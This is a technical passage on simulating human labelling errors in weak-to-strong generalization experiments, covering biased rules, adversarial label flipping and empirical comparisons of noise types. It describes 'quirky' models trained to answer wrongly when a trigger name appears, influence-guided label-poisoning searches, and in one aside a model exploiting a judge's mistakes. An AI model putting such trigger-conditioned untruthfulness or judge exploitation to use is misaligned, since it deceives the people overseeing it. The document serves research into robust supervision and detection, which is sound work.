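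In a variant of the earlier example, each of the 10,000 science questions comes with a proposed answer, which the supervisor marks "true" or "false". Half of the answers are right. A language model has written all of them in tones that range from hesitant to certain, and tone is unrelated to correctness. The experimenter rates the confidence of each answer from 0 to 100, ranks the 5,000 wrong answers by that rating, and changes the labels of the 2,000 most confident from "false" to "true", which gives an error rate of 20%.

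About 2,000 of the right answers sound equally confident, and they keep their "true" labels. So every confident answer has the label "true", and every hesitant answer has the correct label. Assume that both of the following students can tell right answers from wrong ones:

- A student that doesn't register tone finds that 60% of wrong answers have the label "false". It follows the majority and scores close to 100%, for a PGR near 1.
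- A student that registers tone can fit all 10,000 labels by answering "true" whenever an answer is confident or right. It scores 80% and has a PGR of 0.

Real judges would not accept every confident wrong answer. The experimenter can allow for this by spreading the same 2,000 errors over more answers, so that the simulated judge accepts only some of the confident wrong ones. The table shows the result for a student that detects tone and learns the more common label for each kind of answer.

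| Share of confident wrong answers marked "true" | Wrong answers that count as confident | Student's score | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2,000 | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 2,500 | 75% | −0.25 |
| 60% | 3,333 | 67% | −0.67 |
| 40% | 5,000 (all of them) | 100% | 1 |

The error rate is 20% in every row. In the second and third rows, the judge follows a bias most of the time, but the student learns to follow it always and becomes worse than the judge. In the last row, tone no longer matters, and the rule is equivalent to flipping 40% of the "false" labels at random. A paper that uses a rule like this should therefore report how often the rule applies as well as the overall error rate.

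All of these errors turn "false" into "true", so the random flips used for comparison must do the same, as with any one-sided error. The experimenter can also balance the rule by marking the 1,000 most confident wrong answers "true" and the 1,000 most hesitant right answers "false", though this simulates a second bias.

If confident answers are more often right, as they probably are in practice, the student can learn to rely on tone even from clean labels. In that case, more answers must also be classified as confident to get 2,000 wrong ones. Keeping tone and correctness unrelated makes the result easier to interpret but less realistic.

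### Training a model to make the mistake

Some mistakes are hard to express as rules. For example, no list of keywords will find every statement that someone with a misconception about summer would misjudge, but a language model can apply that misconception to new statements.

Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models on each of their twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. When the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, training rewarded the correct answer, and when "Bob" appeared it rewarded the answer from the rule. The same model could then answer in either way. Mallen and colleagues did not use the models as supervisors, but the recipe needs few changes:

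1. Write some questions that the misconception affects and some that it doesn't, with the answers that a person who holds it would give.
2. Fine-tune a model on these answers under the name Bob and on correct answers under the name Alice.
3. Have the model answer every seed question under both names.
4. Use Bob's answers as the seed labels, and compare both sets with the clean ground truth.

The Alice answers serve as a check. If the model gets a question wrong under both names, the cause is probably its own weakness rather than the misconception. The experimenter can correct such labels or report them separately.

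An easier alternative to training is to prompt the model to answer like somebody who holds the misconception about summer. The model may stop applying the belief halfway through or apply it to questions it shouldn't affect, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers.

Models can also have difficulty learning the wrong labels, as Mallen and colleagues found with two tasks, one on capital cities and one on who wrote which book. The rule for capitals is easy to state, but a model must know the largest city in each region to follow it.

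### Is a written bias too simple?

The main objection to rules and quirky models is that real misjudgements have many overlapping causes, while an experimenter's rule often depends on a single cue. That cue may be easier to learn than any human bias, and also easier to detect. These two problems skew the result in opposite directions.

If the rule is easy to learn, the student copies more of the errors than it would from people, and its PGR is too low. That makes the rule a conservative choice for plain fine-tuning. But if the experiment tests a method for finding bad labels or untruthful answers, a rule that is easy to detect will make the method look better than it is.

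Mallen and colleagues' results suggest that detection can be very easy. They fitted an anomaly detector to the internal activations of their models on easy questions under the name Alice, then used it to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random Bob example as more suspicious than a random Alice example, was about 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. It was close to 1 on almost every task where the two names led to clearly different answers, and roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on the tasks about capitals, authors and science. (The name itself might help the detector a little, and real seed data carry no such marker.)

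*Probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, could also often recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites this finding as a precedent for its method of drawing out hidden knowledge. The best probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers on Bob's hard ones. It is unclear how well probes would work on a student trained only on Bob's labels, because the quirky models were also trained on correct answers throughout.

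The usual reply to the objection is to mix several biases, each as strong as it is in people. A formula for the chance of an error can combine them. Suppose a pilot study with human judges gave

$$\log\frac{P(E=1)}{P(E=0)} = -2.2 + 1.0\,T + 1.5\,M + 0.8\,A$$

where $T$, $M$ and $A$ are 1 if a wrong answer sounds confident, fits a common misconception, or has the backing of an AI assistant, and 0 otherwise. The numbers are invented, although 0.8 is the shift in confidence that Recchia and colleagues measured when the model was wrong. With none of the three cues, the judge makes an error 10% of the time. One cue raises the figure to between 20% and 33%. A misconception combined with either of the others takes it just past one half, and all three together take it to 75%. The experimenter then changes the constant, here −2.2, until the average over the whole dataset reaches the target.

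Such a mixture is harder to describe than a single rule and probably harder to detect, but it can also do much less damage. On most kinds of question the error rate stays below one half, so a student with enough data will learn the correct answers and reproduce errors only where several cues coincide. PGR may therefore rise when an experimenter replaces a crude rule with a realistic mixture.

The pilot study is the main expense. At the rate Recchia and colleagues paid, 1,000 careful judgements would cost $17,500. Without the pilot, the four strengths would be guesses, and it isn't obvious that guessing four numbers is better than guessing one.

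## Adversarial errors

An experimenter who can't predict which mistakes people will make can instead put wrong labels where they do the most harm. A student that performs well despite those errors should also perform well when the errors are elsewhere. Researchers call these worst-case errors *adversarial*, but they use the word in three ways.

| Meaning | What the adversary knows | What it may change |
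| --- | --- | --- |
| A search for the most harmful wrong labels | The correct labels, the student's design and training method, and extra questions on which to measure the harm | The labels of a fixed number of seed questions |
| Reversing the answers the student is surest of | The correct labels, and how confident a clean-trained copy of the student is in each | The labels of a fixed number of seed questions |
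| A bound that covers every possible placement | Usually everything, including the correct rule and the learner's internal state | Labels only, or whole examples, depending on the theorem |

A search or a confidence ranking produces one corrupted dataset for a student to train on, while a bound is a theorem about every dataset the adversary could produce.

### What no learner can guarantee

The classic bound comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, chance picks a share $b$ of the training examples, and the adversary replaces each of these with anything it likes, question as well as label. It has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ on both the true and the false examples only if

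$$b < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $b/(1-b)$. At $b = 20\%$, this limit is 25%, however much data the learner has. With random flips at a rate of 20%, the error can shrink towards zero as the data grow.

A simplified version of the proof uses only counting. Suppose that one kind of question makes up 25% of all questions, and that the learner starts with no information about whether the right answer to it is "true" or "false". The adversary controls a random 2,000 of the 10,000 training examples. The other 8,000 include 2,000 questions of this kind with the right label. The adversary replaces its 2,000 examples with more questions of this kind, all with the wrong label. The learner now has 2,000 labels for each answer, and it would have the same data if the other answer were correct. Whichever answer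 it learns, there is a case in which it gets 25% of all questions wrong. The two counts match whenever $(1-b)\varepsilon = b$, which gives the formula.

A learner that tosses a coin on these questions gets only half of them wrong in either case, for an error rate of 12.5%. (Kearns and Li remark that their results also cover learners that answer at random, but this bound doesn't.) Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that random answers can halve the guaranteed error in general, and works out the best guarantees against other adversaries. One of these is the "nasty" adversary of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, which reads the whole sample before it chooses what to replace. At a rate of 20%, with unlimited data and computation, the lowest error rates that a learner can guarantee are:

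| What the adversary controls | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random flips) | 0% | 0% |
| Labels, at positions that chance picks | 0% | 0% |
| Questions and labels, at positions that chance picks | 25% | 12.5% |
| Labels, at positions it chooses | 40% | 20% |
| Questions and labels, at positions it chooses | 40% | 30% |

Choosing which labels to reverse matters more than being able to rewrite the questions. As in the earlier example with grouped questions, 2,000 well-placed reversals can mislead a student about nearly 4,000 questions, because each reversal both removes a correct label and adds a wrong one.

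The gap between the two columns depends on questions that appear many times in the data. Blanc shows that without such repeats, a deterministic learner can do about as well as a randomized one. Seed data mostly consist of distinct questions, so the right-hand column is more relevant. For an adversary that chooses which labels to reverse, that column gives an error rate of 20%, the same as the supervisor's. Therefore, no method can guarantee a positive PGR for every placement of the wrong labels.

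### Bounded noise

The second row of the table describes *bounded noise*, also called Massart noise, which lies between random flips and an adversary that freely chooses which labels to flip. Each question $x$ has its own chance $\eta(x)$ of a wrong label, up to a cap $\eta$ below one half. In *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) describe this as an adversary that can either reverse the labels at randomly drawn positions or leave them alone.

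Correct labels are then in the majority on every kind of question, so averaging still works. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) gives a bound for a learner that chooses from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules, one of them correct. With $n$ labels and a chance $\delta$ of failure, the learned rule disagrees with the corrupted labels more often than the correct rule does by at most about

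$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n(1-2\eta)}$$

Dividing by $1-2\eta$ again turns this into an error rate on the clean answers, so the number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, the same factor as for random flips. Diochnos also proves that a learner that minimises disagreements needs no more data against this kind of adversary than against random flips.

Suppose that no question has more than a 20% chance of a wrong label, and that nearly all questions have no chance of one. A learner with unlimited computing time could find an almost perfect rule. But *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) proves that a broad class of fast algorithms, those that use the data only through averages, can't guarantee an error rate below 20%. The result concerns rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, on data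 built to be as hard to learn from as possible. It doesn't predict what fine-tuning a language model would do, but it shows that a low average rate of wrong labels doesn't guarantee that these algorithms will find an accurate rule.

### Searching for the most harmful labels

To run an experiment, you need one particular set of wrong labels. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a greedy search for one. The attacker reverses one label, trains the student, measures its error on a validation set, and restores the label. After trying every label, the attacker keeps the reversal that produced the highest error and repeats the process with the remaining labels.

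Choosing 2,000 of 10,000 labels like this would take about 18 million training runs, so attackers use shortcuts. The usual one is to estimate, without retraining, how much reversing each label would change the loss on a given test question. This change is called the label's *influence*. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reverses the most influential label, recalculates the influences using only the network's top layer, and repeats. This attack aims to change the answer to one test question with as few reversals as possible. An experimenter who wants to lower the whole score would instead add up the influences over many questions.

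The same paper also proves that no set of reversals up to a certain size can change a given answer. For example, if a nearest-neighbour student takes the majority label of the 25 closest seed questions, and 20 are labelled "true" and 5 "false", any 7 reversals leave a majority for "true", but 8 can overturn it. For more complicated students, the number of reversals the answer is proven to withstand is usually smaller than the number the best known attack needs, and the true limit lies somewhere in between.

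In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, GPT-2 scored 82.3% with 40% random flips and 75.5% with flips chosen by influence. These scores are 22.3 and 15.5 points above a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, so PGR was about 30% lower with the chosen flips, whatever the strong ceiling was.

That is far from the theoretical worst case, in which flipping a chosen 40% of the labels could mislead a student about 80% of the questions. What GPT-2 learned in pretraining may have limited the damage, or the influence estimates may have been poor. I would not put much weight on the 6.8 points, since Llama-2's accuracy in the same paper varied by far more than that between random seeds.

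Older evidence comes from simpler models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, cites an attack on support vector machines, a type of classifier, in which chosen flips did damage even when the training method was designed to be robust. It also cites an attack that worked on linear models whose details the attacker couldn't see. An experimenter could therefore search for damaging flips on a small model and reuse them on a larger one, but would have to check that they still do more harm there than random flips.

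### Reversing the answers the student is surest of

A confidence ranking avoids the search altogether. Burns and colleagues included a version of it among the error patterns they compared, reversing the labels that their clean-trained student got right most confidently. The recipe is short:

1. Split the seed questions into five parts. Train a copy of the student on clean labels for four of them, and record the probability it gives to the right answer on each question in the fifth. Repeat until every question has a score. (The model that sets the strong ceiling is no use here, because it has trained on all the seed questions and will be confident about nearly all of them.)
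2. Average the scores over a few training runs, because many questions will score close to 1 and their order will partly be luck.
3. Rank the questions within each class and reverse the labels from the top down until the error rate is right.
4. Make a control set with the same number of random flips in each class.

With more than two classes, the experimenter also has to choose which wrong label to assign. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) suggests the class with the largest training loss, which is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. People more often choose a plausible wrong answer, so the class the model ranks second would be more realistic.

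Other flips could do more harm than these. Suppose the 10,000 science questions fall into 100 kinds of 100 questions each, a student learns the majority label for each kind, and a copy trained on clean labels is about equally confident on all questions of the same kind.

| Where the wrong labels go | Kinds with a wrong majority | Student's score | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 at random, about 20 per kind | 0 | 100% | 1 |
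| All 100 labels in the 20 surest kinds | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| 51 labels in each of 39 kinds | 39 | 61% | −0.95 |

The confidence ranking spends 100 reversals on each kind where 51 would do. A search could find the cheaper pattern.

The ranking can also make the test too easy for some methods. The auxiliary confidence loss blends the supervisor's label with the student's own true-or-false prediction. If a student gives a true statement a probability of 0.95 and the label is "false", the blended target with $\alpha = 0.75$ is 0.75, and the student keeps its correct answer. A method that relies on the student's confidence may therefore do well because the wrong labels contradict the student's most confident answers. The experimenter can check this by running a second version that reverses labels from the bottom of the ranking, where the student is least confident.

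### The case for assuming the worst

Adversarial errors are attractive because researchers don't have to predict which mistakes people will make. Someone reviewing a million lines of code may make kinds of mistakes that no pilot study has recorded. If a method worked for every placement of 2,000 wrong labels, it would also work with that reviewer's labels, as long as no more than 2,000 of them were wrong.

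Some seed data also have real adversaries. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists several ways in which somebody could change labels without touching the questions, such as tampering with the labelling software, working for the data provider or controlling some of the crowd workers. (A model trained to win a judge's approval can also end up finding the judge's mistakes, though nobody set it that task.)

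An experiment tests only one placement of the flipped labels. A greedy search adds one flip at a time, so it can miss labels that do harm only when flipped together. Flips that hurt one training method may also barely affect another, so comparing two methods on flips chosen against the first gives the second an easier test. Searching separately against each method fixes that, but the methods then train on different data. It's probably best to report results both with a shared set of flips and with a separate set chosen against each method.

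### When the labels describe another rule

A more basic objection is that adversarial errors can make a task impossible. In the earlier example with science answers in different tones, every answer that was right or sounded confident had the label "true". Those labels contain 2,000 mistakes if the task is to mark the right answers, but none if it is to mark answers that are right or sound confident. The data are identical in both cases, so a method that recovers the first rule would get the second one wrong. Because the data don't determine which rule was intended, failing to find it is weak evidence against the method. The proof of Kearns and Li's bound relies on the same ambiguity.

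Collecting more unlabelled questions doesn't help. Li and Cai prove that, even with unlimited unlabelled data, any procedure without clean labels will misjudge whether the student has improved on its supervisor at least half the time in at least one of their two worlds, which differ only in the correct answers.

Pretraining gives the student some information beyond the labels. It may make "right" a more natural concept for the student than "right or confident", and weak-to-strong training relies on biases of this kind. If the student still learns the wrong rule, the experimenter learns something useful, that the bias was too weak to outweigh the labels. However, an adversary with detailed knowledge of the student could choose a rival rule that is just as natural for it, and the experimenter would again learn little from the failure.

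One way to answer the objection is to restrict the adversary to errors that people could make. This is possible with CIFAR-10 because three workers labelled each image, and at least one of them was wrong on 40.2% of the images. The adversary can choose any half of those images and give each a wrong label that a worker gave it. The error rate is then about 20%, and workers made all of the errors, though no single worker made them all.

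The experimenter can also cap the error rate on each kind of question. With a cap of 40%, the correct labels stay in the majority, the noise is bounded, and a student with enough data can recover the right answers. But this cap rules out any misconception that most people share, which is the sort of error that does lasting damage. If the cap is above one half, the adversary can again make the labels support the wrong answer on some kinds of question. Adversarial errors were originally attractive because they could cover errors nobody had thought of, and any restriction based on known human errors gives up some of that coverage.

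The other answer is to give every method a small set of clean labels. Suppose two rules fit the corrupted data equally well but disagree on 20% of questions. Each randomly chosen clean label has a 20% chance of showing which rule is right, so 21 labels have a 99% chance of including at least one that does, since $0.8^{21} \approx 0.009$. With 83 clean labels, the student has the same chance of ruling out a million wrong rules, each wrong on at least 20% of questions. For linear students, Li and Cai similarly find that the number of clean labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how much uncertainty the other evidence leaves, not on the size of the student's representation.

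If a student trains on 10,000 corrupted labels and 83 clean ones, its score might come entirely from the clean labels. As a control, the experimenter should also train a copy of the student on the clean labels alone.

The source of the clean labels also matters. On a task beyond human ability, people could probably give reliable answers only to the easier questions. If the adversary reverses labels only on the hard ones, the right rule and its rival both fit every clean label, so the clean labels don't help the student. Drawing them at random from all 10,000 questions therefore gives the student help that people might not be able to provide.

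## Experiments that compared the kinds of error

If the averaging argument is right, errors a student can reproduce should do more lasting harm than random ones. Burns and colleagues tested this most directly, in three appendix experiments that held the error rate fixed and varied how easily the student could copy its supervisor. Studies in medicine, robotics and image recognition have also compared kinds of error, and two found random errors more harmful.

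### Errors the student can copy

The first experiment used the SciQ science questions and gave each supervisor only some of the student's input features. Supervisors and students were linear classifiers, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers, then gave true-or-false labels to another 13,000, which became the seed data.

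With these labels, the students barely improved on their supervisors. On new questions they agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned its mistakes. (Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data were finite and training included a light penalty on large weights.)

Burns and colleagues then flipped correct answers at random until the resulting labels were exactly as accurate as each supervisor's. This time the students were substantially more accurate than the labels they had learned from.

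In the third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping various shares of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The students performed roughly as well as that supervisor did without the flips, reproducing its own mistakes but not the added noise.

Human labels probably contain both kinds of error, and PGR can be misleading when they do. Suppose a supervisor is right on 75% of questions and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels. The share of correct labels falls to $0.8 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 25 = 65\%$. If the student reaches 75% and the strong ceiling is 85%, the student's PGR is 10/20 = 0.5 when measured against the flipped labels, but 0 when measured against the supervisor's original labels.

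### Six sets of labels with one error rate

For the second experiment, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels for each of several language tasks. A weak model produced one set. They made the other five by reversing correct labels until the error rate matched the weak model's.

| Set of labels | Which labels are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Weak model | The ones a small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
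| Longest prompt | Those on the questions with the most characters |
| Shortest prompt | Those on the questions with the fewest characters |
| Ceiling model unconfident | Those on which the clean-trained student is least confident |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | Those that the clean-trained student gets right with the most confidence |

They report that the students' results varied "wildly" between the six sets, although the error rate was the same in all of them. They add that it is trivial to pick errors from which students recover well, such as random noise, which they consider very unlike the human errors they ultimately want to study.

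The longest-prompt errors are an easy bias to learn. If the error rate is 20%, the labels are wrong on exactly the longest fifth of the questions. A student that detects question length can fit every label by reversing its answers on the long ones.

The six sets also produced different training curves. With labels from a weak model, students often improved at first and then began to learn the weak model's errors, though the auxiliary confidence loss reduced this effect. With the longest-prompt errors, students started copying the errors much sooner. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training. Stopping early would therefore help a student trained on weak-model labels but hold back one trained on random flips, so a single stopping point would favor some kinds of error over others.

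Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, found a similar contrast in pretrained language models such as RoBERTa. Errors that didn't depend on the text had little effect. The models improved first and memorised the noise later, and a validation set with the same noise was good enough to show when to stop. Errors that did depend on the text, which came from automatic labelling rules, were harder to deal with. The models often fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones, and the noisy validation set no longer identified the best model, so Zhu needed a small set of clean labels. (Burns and colleagues often saw no late decline with random flips, perhaps because their students made too few passes through the data to memorise them.)

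The two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence differ in how much a student loses by copying them. In an invented example, a ceiling model gets 8,500 of 10,000 questions right, including 1,100 of the 2,000 it is least sure of and all of the 2,000 it is most sure of.

| Where the student learns to reverse its answer | Correct answers | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the 2,000 least confident questions | 8,300 | 0.6 |
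| On the 2,000 most confident questions | 6,500 | −3 |

In the first row, the student loses 1,100 correct answers but gains 900, because it would have got those questions wrong anyway.

Errors on the student's weak spots look mild when the experimenter compares the student with its own starting point, but less so in a comparison with its ceiling, because they can still prevent it from learning anything new. *SIMIT* focuses on this problem because further training on such errors reinforces mistakes the model already makes. Its comparison of five self-training methods therefore counts correct and incorrect supervision separately for questions that the base model gets wrong.

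The six sets may differ in more than which labels are wrong. The weak models gave soft labels in the main language experiments. If they also did so here, the weak-model set contained information about confidence that the five sets of reversed labels lacked.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the weak model's labels but added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and then asked for the student's opinion. The student could now match its training labels by repeating the verdict.

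| Training method | PGR, original prompts | PGR, verdict in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The supervisor made the same mistakes in both columns, so neither the number of errors nor their location can explain the difference. This comparison is the best evidence that imitability matters in its own right.

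The confidence loss probably failed here because the student learned almost immediately to repeat the supervisor's verdict, after which its own answer matched the supervisor's. The loss still helped on several tasks, which fits the wide spread around 0.046.

The experiment is an extreme case, because a student of human supervisors would normally have to predict their answers from the question alone, and no student can do that perfectly. PGR should therefore approach zero as models get closer to predicting their supervisors perfectly.

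### Random flips against likely confusions

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and two-choice tasks. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, made a similar comparison on a much smaller pretrained model. This model reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 messages and tested it on 1,065 others. Random noise could replace a correct label with any other option, while "confusable-pair" noise always used the wrong option that models trained on clean data ranked highest.

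Clean labels gave an accuracy of 86.9%. Random noise at 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and confusable-pair noise at the same rate lowered it by 7.4. If the supervisor's score is 80%, the PGR is about 0.5 with random noise and just below zero with confusable-pair noise. Random noise at 40% reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, so by interpolation, confusable-pair noise at 20% did about as much harm as random noise at 35%.

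The clean figure is an average over four runs, but each noisy figure comes from a single run, and a language model wrote all the messages and labels. Confusable-pair noise also differs from random noise in two ways at once, because it puts all of an option's errors on one alternative and that alternative is plausible. On a question with twelve options, random noise at 20% gives each wrong option less than 2% of the labels, so the right option leads by about 78 points. When one alternative gets all the errors, the lead is 60 points, and a student needs more data to detect it. Khan and Misri didn't run a version with a fixed but implausible alternative, which would have shown how much of the damage came from concentration alone.

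### Outlines of brain tumours

With medical images, researchers can vary the consistency of errors by degrees. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained four networks to mark tumour areas in slices of brain scans. They corrupted the marked areas in the training data and scored the networks against uncorrupted ones using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of the areas. A perfect match scores 1.

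| Damage to the training data | Loss relative to clean training |
| --- | --- |
| Random warping, mild | None measurable |
| Random warping, unrealistically strong | 4% to 6% |
| Every area shifted by 5 pixels | About 10% |
| Every area shifted by 30 pixels | About 53% for three networks, 27% for the fourth |
| The left side of every tumour missing | 5% to 8% |
| A random rectangle missing, with sides at least half as long as the tumour's | Less than with the left side missing |
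| A random rectangle of any size missing | None |

The errors in the last three rows all remove half of the tumour on average. The damage was greatest when the same half was missing every time and disappeared when the missing part varied most.

Even so, the networks' scores fell by only 5% to 8% when they were trained without the left side. An area that covers exactly half of a tumour has a Dice score of $2 \times 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67$ against the whole, a third below a perfect match. Tumour tissue probably looks much the same on both sides, so the networks had trouble learning which half to leave out. A consistent error can therefore be hard for a student to imitate if the student can't recognise where it applies.

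GenSeg, the network that coped best with the 30-pixel shift, was also trained to turn images of diseased brains into healthy ones and back. This gave it information about tumour locations that didn't depend on the damaged labels.

The comparison has a flaw that favours random errors. Vorontsov and Kadoury redrew the random warps and rectangles on every pass through the data, so a network was trained on many versions of each tumour's marked area, and the warped ones were right on average. The shift and the missing left side were the same on every pass. The only random error they kept fixed throughout training was a swap of marked areas between some of the scans, which lowered the score far more than leaving those scans out. The swap is closer to a fixed random flip than to a biased error, as they class it, because nothing in a scan predicts which wrong area it will get.

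### X-rays and one-sided errors

Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, found no clear difference between random and systematic errors. They trained an image network on 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half of them with pneumonia. The dataset was meant to imitate one that several doctors had divided up and labelled separately, and 5% to 25% of its labels were made wrong. Random errors went in both directions, whereas a "biased reader" made only one kind of error, labelling either healthy children as ill or ill children as healthy.

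Hibi and colleagues scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random healthy one. For each extra percentage point of wrong labels, AUC fell by 0.0043 with random errors, 0.0045 with missed illness and 0.0050 with false alarms. Differences this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.74).

The theory of random flips predicts this result. The biased readers' errors depended only on the correct label, so within the healthy group chance decided which X-rays got the wrong one. Let $a$ be the share of ill children labelled healthy and $b$ the share of healthy children labelled ill. If a share $\eta$ of similar X-rays show pneumonia, the share with that label is

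$$\tilde\eta = b + (1-a-b)\,\eta$$

As long as $a + b$ is below 1, this rises with $\eta$, so the labels still rank the X-rays in the right order. At an overall error rate of 25%, random errors have $a = b = 0.25$ and false alarms have $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. The factor $1-a-b$ is one half in both cases, so the signal the network has to detect is equally weak.

AUC depends only on how the network ranks the X-rays, so it doesn't show the harm that one-sided errors do. With $b = 0.5$, half of the labels on clearly healthy X-rays are "pneumonia", so a network that predicts the majority label does no better than chance on them. With random errors at 25%, the majority label on the same X-rays is still correct. An experiment that measured accuracy might well have found a difference between the two kinds of error.

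Hibi and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they introduced don't depend on the image. They expect that a bias shared by all readers, such as one about ambiguous areas around a lesion, would be nearly impossible to correct.

### What robots learn from clumsy operators

Some of a supervisor's errors pass to the student more than others. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team trained a two-armed robot to move blocks by imitating people who operated it by remote control. Operators often pause, overshoot or take a detour because the video lags or the controls are awkward. The team trained four policies (programs that choose the robot's movements) on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 were clumsy.

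| Measure | Added to the demonstrations, 0% to 80% clumsy | Added to the robot's own movements | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the wrist's path | 0.215 m | 0.194 m | about 90% |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 2.17 rad/s³ | 0.98 rad/s³ | about 45% |

The robot smoothed out more than half of the added jerkiness but followed nearly all of the detours. This may be because operators jerk at different moments, so the jerks partly cancel out, while a detour takes the arm to places where the demonstrations show it continuing the detour. The team didn't test this explanation. It tentatively attributes the remaining roughness to the robot planning its movements in short chunks, which may not fit together well after training on hesitant demonstrations.

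The clumsy demonstrations still completed the task, so they would not have counted as errors in a success rate. But the robot was slower, taking 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3.

Language models' errors are similarly uneven. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies a model trained on a large language model's labels to find names of people, places and organisations in text. The large model had also made an error in about 80% of the places where the trained model missed a name or marked its boundaries wrongly, compared with 55% of the places where it put a name in the wrong category. Some of this overlap may come from names that are hard for any model, but a single error rate for the supervisor would hide the difference between these kinds of error.

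### A case where random noise taught less

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, compared two sources of imperfect labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The first was a simulated labeller, a network they trained on separate images until it was right about 90% of the time. The second kept each correct label with 90% probability and otherwise drew one of the ten categories at random, including the correct one, so about 91% of its labels were right.

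Robinson and colleagues gave their students clean labels as well as imperfect ones. They first trained a network on the many imperfect labels, then froze it and trained a second network on a small clean set, using what the first had learned. They measured how fast the error fell as the number of clean labels $n$ grew. If the error is proportional to $1/n^\gamma$, a larger $\gamma$ means faster learning.

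| Imperfect labels | $\gamma$ | Clean labels needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 0.45 | about 4.6 times as many |
| Random noise | 0.81 | 2.4 times as many |
| Simulated labeller | 0.97 | 2.0 times as many |

(In the last two rows the number of imperfect labels grew with the square of $n$, so twice as many clean labels came with four times as many imperfect ones.)

The simulated labeller's errors depended on the image and were presumably easier to imitate, yet its labels led to faster learning. Robinson and colleagues' bound on the student's error may explain why. It has one term for how badly the first network predicts the imperfect labels and another for how well the second learns from the clean ones. Random flips are unpredictable, so the first term stays high however much data there is. That term is lower for a labeller with consistent habits, which is easier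 to predict.

Suppose the imperfect labels always swap "truck" and "automobile". A student trained only on these labels will get every truck and every automobile wrong. But to reproduce the swap, it has to learn to tell trucks from automobiles, and a handful of clean labels is then enough to correct the names. Imperfect labels can be useful even if they aren't attempts at the right answer. In another experiment, each handwritten digit's label was its remainder after division by five, so 2 and 7 had the same label, and $\gamma$ still rose from 0.89 to 1.52.

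The comparison between the two kinds of noise comes from one dataset and one simulated labeller. The exponents describe how quickly the error falls, not how low it is at a given number of labels.

### Wrong pictures from the web

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, compared random label flips with mistakes from image searches. They searched the web for the names of categories in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 kinds of object) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). Three to five people then checked whether each picture matched its label, making about 800,000 judgements in total. The researchers used the wrongly labelled pictures to replace between 0% and 80% of the original training images, and made matching datasets with random flips.

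| Dataset and training | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, web errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% |

These figures are averages over ten error rates, and each uses the best accuracy the network reached during training. The web errors did much less harm in three of the four rows. The exception was fine-tuning on Mini-ImageNet, where the difference was small and depended on stopping training at peak accuracy. Networks trained on random flips lost more accuracy after their peak, and by the end of training the web errors were less harmful in that case too.

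Jiang and colleagues suggest that a wrong picture from a web search does less harm than a randomly mislabeled one because it resembles the right pictures. A search for one kind of beetle may return another kind, whereas a random flip may label a bus "beetle".

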